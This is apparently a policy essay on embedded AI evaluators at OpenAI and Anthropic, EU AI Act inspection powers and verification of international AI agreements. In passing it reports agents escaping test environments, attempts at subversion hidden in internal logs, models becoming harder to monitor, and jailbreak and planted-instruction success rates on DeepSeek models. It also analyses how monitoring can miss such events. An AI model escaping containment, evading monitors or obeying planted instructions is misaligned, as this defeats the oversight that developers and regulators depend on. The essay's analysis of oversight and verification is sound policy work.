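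Apollo has six people at OpenAI, the same number METR has at Anthropic, but their scope is narrower. They can query intermediate checkpoints and see relevant code, training data, rewards and reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold material merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can talk to, though Apollo may suggest names.

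Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Von Arx noted that only two of the four organizations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to other employees.

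The critics are right that evaluators who can talk only to approved staff don't have the employee-like access they were promised. But limited access can still support a strong finding on a narrow question. METR sets its own priorities and decides what to search for within the training run OpenAI has agreed to open up.

### Who controls what the public reads

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring anyone embedded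 at one company from working at another at the same time.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications. It did reserve the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was following its usual practice of redacting confidential information, not seeking approval over the full text of reports. The October and November terms are consistent with these replies, but Reuters could still be right about the earlier talks. One Reuters source said Anthropic's position had already shifted by 8 October.

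The remaining argument is over redactions, because the facts a company most wants to protect may be the ones a reader needs to judge the risk. METR's November report, for example, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give about its estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

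Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, accepted that the many redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that disclosing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a good reason to hide the methods but a weaker one to hide the size of the speed-up, since knowing the size would help a rival much less in copying it. McCandlish also said METR's review had begun well before the embedded programme and was separate from it.

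Readers can allow for a redaction only if they know about it. Under the terms of the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report and published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. Apollo negotiated better terms for its pilot, which allow it to explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to discuss the limits of its work publicly an essential part of the agreement.

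Apollo's terms for interviews are more restrictive. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo could publish this if monitoring records confirmed the gap. Without access to those records, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had declined and how this limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from false rumours, but it also gives the company some control over the evidence that interviews are best at producing.

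### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported that the company had accused them of mishandling confidential information, including by passing material to an outside safety organization. The early reports did not identify the information or the organization.

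The three reject this explanation. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, and did not specify what he had done. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied sharing its intellectual property. In an open letter, the three warned that their dismissals were discouraging former colleagues from speaking freely.

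OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it cited a thorough investigation and a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described. The company declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. It also said it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and that it was still finalizing contracts with outside assessors. It announced those agreements five weeks later, so Korbak's fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR has not come true so far.

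The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not described the conduct it objected to, and the researchers have an interest in being believed. Either way, employees who don't know what their colleagues supposedly did wrong will probably be more careful about what they tell an evaluator. A written rule on what staff may share would make them less afraid to talk. OpenAI's list of approved employees gives those on it some clarity, but it doesn't help an employee who has noticed a problem and isn't on it.

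### Money, small teams and closeness

An embedded evaluator depends on the company for access and sometimes for income. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, while non-profits in Anthropic's pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. In an open letter, evaluators argue that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that would seem to rule out Accenture.

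Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires evaluators to be independent, which includes holding no equity in the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's business, but the people who run the joint group might not welcome a damaging report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical because evaluators are useful only if people trust their reports. Publishing the contract would be a good way to show that independence.

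METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for research and engineering. Neither Boise State Public Radio nor ITPro reported whether OpenAI is paying Apollo, Transluce or Goodfire. Goodfire's role looks closest to consulting, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator still has a reason to please a company that might buy it.

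Evaluators can also soften a report without being paid. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and said that, apart from the company's redactions, OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They also said that their drafting and editing choices reflected a worry that developers might stop inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This admission is probably the best evidence so far that dependence on access affects what evaluators write. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

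Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike Anthropic, a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home. The scale also differs. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks get teams of resident examiners with rotating staff, while six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

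A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a company has logs of a million internal sessions, ten of which contain an attempt at subversion. If six people each read 100 randomly chosen sessions a day for 80 working days, they will read 48,000, or 4.8%. They will have about a 39% chance of reading at least one of the ten, and the reading will take all their time. Software can search all million sessions, but it works best on behaviour that people have thought to look for. A team of six is more reasonable for a narrow task such as SecureBio's, whose whole subject is one chapter of a report.

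The companies' proposed protections against leaks could weaken the teams further. If evaluators could work at only one company at a time, they would have fewer opportunities to build the shared expertise that Apollo describes, and each team would depend more on a single host. METR's approach at Anthropic has fewer drawbacks. Its embedded team works behind an internal barrier, so even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

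### What conclusions each depth of access supports

In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed a scale for such reviews with four AI Assurance Levels (AAL-1 to AAL-4). The levels range from an audit of a particular system over a limited time to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The scale makes it easier to judge how much an evaluator could conclude about, for example, whether a company's models had attempted subversion during internal use.

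With the access typical of a short audit at AAL-1, evaluators could report how a model behaved in their tests, but little about what it had done on the company's own servers. At the middle levels, with more records and more time, they could report that they had found no attempt in the logs they received and explain how likely the monitors were to miss one. If they stayed for months and could choose which logs to open, they could also check whether the company kept its monitors running between reports. METR's team at Anthropic seems best placed to reach such conclusions.

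Only AAL-4 would support the conclusion that no attempt had occurred even if the company wanted to hide one. None of the 2026 agreements comes close to this, because the company still supplies the records. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. An evaluator who misses such a gap won't know to ask for the missing records. To rule out missing records, evaluators would need a log that the company can't edit, such as one that numbers and signs every session as it happens, much as the IAEA's cameras sign each image.

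## Official inspection of AI across borders

METR and Apollo are inside AI companies because the companies invited them. A government can demand access, but it has little power over buildings in another country. This matters for the European Union, whose AI Act covers companies that sell AI there even if they are based elsewhere.

The act has different inspection rules for AI systems and general-purpose models. A general-purpose model can do many tasks, and a system is a product built on a model, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants.

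### Inspecting AI systems

National authorities supervise most AI systems. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 75*, the AI Office, part of the Commission (the EU's executive), supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines.

The European Commission's text of *Article 74* lets national authorities remotely use, "as appropriate", two powers from the European Union's general product law, *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). Authorities can carry out unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products, and they can acquire samples, under a false identity if necessary, and take them apart to see how they work. Article 74 does not explain how an official would inspect a site remotely. The sampling power suits remote work much better, because an official could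 open an account under an assumed name and test a chatbot before its developer knew about the check.

For "high-risk" systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, authorities can also get full access to the documentation and training data, including remotely. They can see the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have not been enough. However, the main duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 or August 2028, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), so authorities have little to enforce through these inspections yet.

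An amendment in July 2026 gave the AI Office its own power to inspect the systems it supervises, remotely or on site. According to *Article 75a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, inspectors may examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms or records. They may enter business premises only in the EU. If a company obstructs them, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that any use of force is proportionate but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.

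Unlike the power of entry, the power to demand documents applies wherever the company stores them. An official in Dublin could demand a file stored on a server in California but could not enter the data centre. The AI Office can also order a company to keep data the Office may need later. This is particularly useful in a remote inspection, where officials would not see anyone deleting files.

### Access to general-purpose models

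Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model to judge whether the company is complying with the AI Act, if its answers to earlier questions were not enough, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union. The Office must first consult a board of member states. It may also discuss the company's own tests and safeguards with it before requesting access.

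The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what the Commission can request. Its decision must specify the type of access, the conditions and the deadline. The access may include:

- an API or the company's internal tools
- the source code and the model's weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running.

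The Commission may ask for as much access as the company's employees have, if this suits the purpose of the evaluation. Evaluators who can change the system's state could run experiments like the one in which Apollo and OpenAI edited a model's reasoning. Access to the hosting infrastructure could help evaluators confirm that the weights they test are the ones customers use.

The Commission can also set minimum speeds, which stops a company from providing access that is too slow for the test to be practical. An evaluation with 50,000 queries would take almost five weeks at one query a minute, but less than an hour and a half at ten a second.

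The company may have to switch off logs that could track the Commission's access, as far as needed to keep the evaluation confidential. The Commission could still let the company record the time and volume of queries, as developers could in voluntary tests, so that it might notice someone using stolen credentials.

The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider any ownership, staff or resources they share with a provider, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert, but it could count against organizations such as Apollo, which know the companies' systems well because they have worked with them. The Commission may therefore have to choose less experienced experts to get more independent ones. Companies can object to an expert but cannot veto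 the appointment.

Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation gives officials a right to enter a building. If a model provider refuses access, the Commission has to rely on penalties.

### The company's right to reply

The European Commission's text of *Article 101* requires the Commission to send a model's provider its preliminary findings and give the provider an opportunity to be heard before fining it. The implementing regulation lets the provider respond in writing but gives it no right to an oral hearing. The provider has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus supporting evidence. It can ask for more time, but the Commission doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late.

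Written replies suit much of this work because a company can attach its own test results and code. They are less suitable for resolving a misunderstanding about how a test worked, which two engineers might clear up in a short conversation. The regulation does not forbid such a meeting, but the company cannot insist on one. The minimum period of three weeks could also be too short for the company to repeat the whole evaluation if the Commission's experts tested a model for a month.

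The company can see the Commission's file only after it receives the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents that the findings mention, with other parties' secrets redacted. Normally, only named outside lawyers and technical experts can see the rest of the file unredacted, and they may not share what they read with the company. This protects, for example, a competitor that supplied evidence. But the company engineers who know the model best may be unable to answer part of the Commission's case. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold documents even from the outside experts, and it does not disclose its internal documents.

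The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Under the 2019 regulation, national authorities must normally give a company at least ten working days to be heard before they act against it over an AI system. In urgent cases, they can act first and hear the company afterwards.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on models took effect on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered training data and copyright. Some of the August requests went to Chinese companies, according to the news site Arab48.

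According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, each request was titled "Simple request for information". The title could mislead, because a company may decline a "simple request" about an AI system, as long as it doesn't give a misleading answer. For requests about a model, Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply.

On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own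 agents were doing. More questions can't uncover incidents that a company has not noticed, but evaluators with access to its logs might find them.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three advocacy groups, supported by computer scientist Stuart Russell and others, argue that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims. The Commission is already building secure test environments to examine advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

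The Commission does not appear to have demanded access to a model yet. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

It is also unclear whether the act covers what happened in those tests. Lawyers dispute its reach, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). The act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument seems strongest for a model already on sale.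 If the model was unreleased, the Commission might have had no power to evaluate it when it did the damage.

### A model hosted outside the Union

Suppose a company develops a general-purpose model outside the Union and runs it on servers in its own country. It earns €2 billion a year worldwide, including €400 million from European customers who use the model through an API or the company's chatbot. It has a sales office in Dublin but no servers in Europe. The AI Act applies to the company because it sells the model in the Union, as the scope article in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* shows.

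| Power | What it reaches | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | The company's records about the model | A fine |
| Access for an evaluation | The model on its foreign servers, over a remote connection | A fine, but no right to enter the data centre |
| Inspection of the chatbot | The Dublin office and the records available there | National authorities help officials get in |
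| Test purchase under an assumed name | The chatbot as customers see it | The test can go ahead without the company's help |
| Restriction or withdrawal | Sales in the Union | A fine, and possibly further action against sales |

The maximum fine for refusing access is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company, that is €60 million, less than two months of its European sales. If the company expected an evaluation to get its model banned, it might prefer to pay the fine. The Commission might also struggle to collect the money if the company kept all its assets abroad.

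The threat of losing European customers is therefore more serious than the fine. According to the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission may ask a company to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about it. A company could try to avoid such a request by blocking the evaluation. But the article does not require an evaluation before a model is restricted, withdrawn or recalled, only that the step be "necessary and appropriate". In urgent cases, the Commission can also temporarily keep a model off the market if there is initial evidence of an infringement. A court might still have to decide whether refusing an evaluation is enough to justify a ban.

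Like an FDA import alert, this pressure works only on a company that wants to keep its customers. The company's own government may also support its refusal. Bloomberg reports that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, and that formal proceedings could increase tensions.

### Testing a model without its developer's help

Evaluators don't need permission to test a model if the developer has published its weights. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as leading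 American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

CAISI belongs to a government that wants American AI to dominate, so it had a motive to publish a comparison unflattering to DeepSeek. But anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the tests on them, which makes the result easier to trust than a similar claim about a closed model. Part of the gap could also come from the service around the American models, because a company that runs its own model can add filters that a downloaded copy does not have.

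Published weights give an evaluator more access than most companies offer voluntarily. The evaluator can fine-tune the model and study its activations for as long as necessary, without the developer seeing the test questions. The developer also can't substitute a different model, because the evaluator has the weights. A European authority could therefore test a foreign model even if the developer ignored its requests.

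Published weights don't show how the company trained the model, what its staff use it for or what they are developing next. The company's hosted service may behave differently from the published version, so evaluators should test both. For a closed model whose developer won't cooperate, they have only a customer account, and a failed test through such an account proves very little. Publication also weakens the EU's last resort, a Commission order to withdraw a model from sale, because nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

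### Checking agreements between states

If governments agreed to limit AI development, they would need to check one another's compliance, but no state could fine another for refusing to admit inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack et al., 2025) argues that states' willingness to make such agreements may depend on whether they can verify them.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten ways to detect unauthorized training runs or data centres. It groups them into methods that need little or no access to the suspected state, methods that need its permission, and methods that depend on rules about advanced chips. The table compares the main methods.

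| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power connections | Small or disguised sites, and what the computers are doing | Usable now |
| Power data | Sites that use enough electricity for many chips | Private generators, and the difference between AI and other computing | Usable where an inspector can get the data |
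| Chip records | How many chips a state should have | Smuggled, resold or secretly made chips | Companies have records, but inspectors would need to combine them |
| Sensors on site | Whether declared chips do the declared work | Chips at undeclared sites | Mostly still to be built or tested |
| Inspections | The number of chips and any hidden equipment at a site | Other sites, and software changes after the visit | Familiar methods, but states would have to agree to them |

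Satellite images and power data work best together. Suppose images show a new building with a 100-megawatt power connection. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, uses 1.4 kilowatts, the site could run about 71,000 chips. That is enough to justify an inquiry, but the building might house an ordinary cloud service. Even if it contains AI chips, neither source shows whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

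Chip records let inspectors account for chips much as they account for uranium. Suppose manufacturers' records show that a state has bought 500,000 chips, and inspectors find 470,000 of them. The missing 30,000 are only 6%, but if each performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, together they could do about 10^26 in 100 days. An agreement that limited training runs to that size could therefore fail because a fairly small share of chips was unaccounted for. Some of the missing chips might simply have broken, so the agreement should require owners to keep failed chips for inspectors to count.

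Sensors could show what the declared chips are doing. For example, a device might record the data passing between the chips while the developer declares what they are computing. Inspectors would then choose parts of the computation at random, repeat them on computers they trust and compare the results. If 1% of the declared work was false, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including some of it. The comparison would have to allow for small differences between types of chip, and the trusted computers would have to be secure enough not to leak the developer's secrets.

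*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers overlap so that a state would have to defeat several at once. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attackers.

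As an invented example, if each of the six layers had an independent 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 88% of the time. But a state that trained a model at a secret site would avoid the three layers that depend on monitored chips. The remaining three would catch it about 66% of the time, and less often if fear kept all potential witnesses silent. Satellite images and chip records would then matter more, because they might reveal the secret site.

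On-site inspections would be the hardest part to negotiate. Inspectors who count a rival's chips also learn where its most valuable computers are, and states with data centres could share Iran's fear that inspections would help their enemies choose targets. A state might accept more inspection if the inspectors came from an international body. Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, and the open letter described by Uuk calls for the EU to support it. Any such body would need to start work before states had built up large stocks of unrecorded chips, because inspectors who arrive later may be unable to count them reliably.
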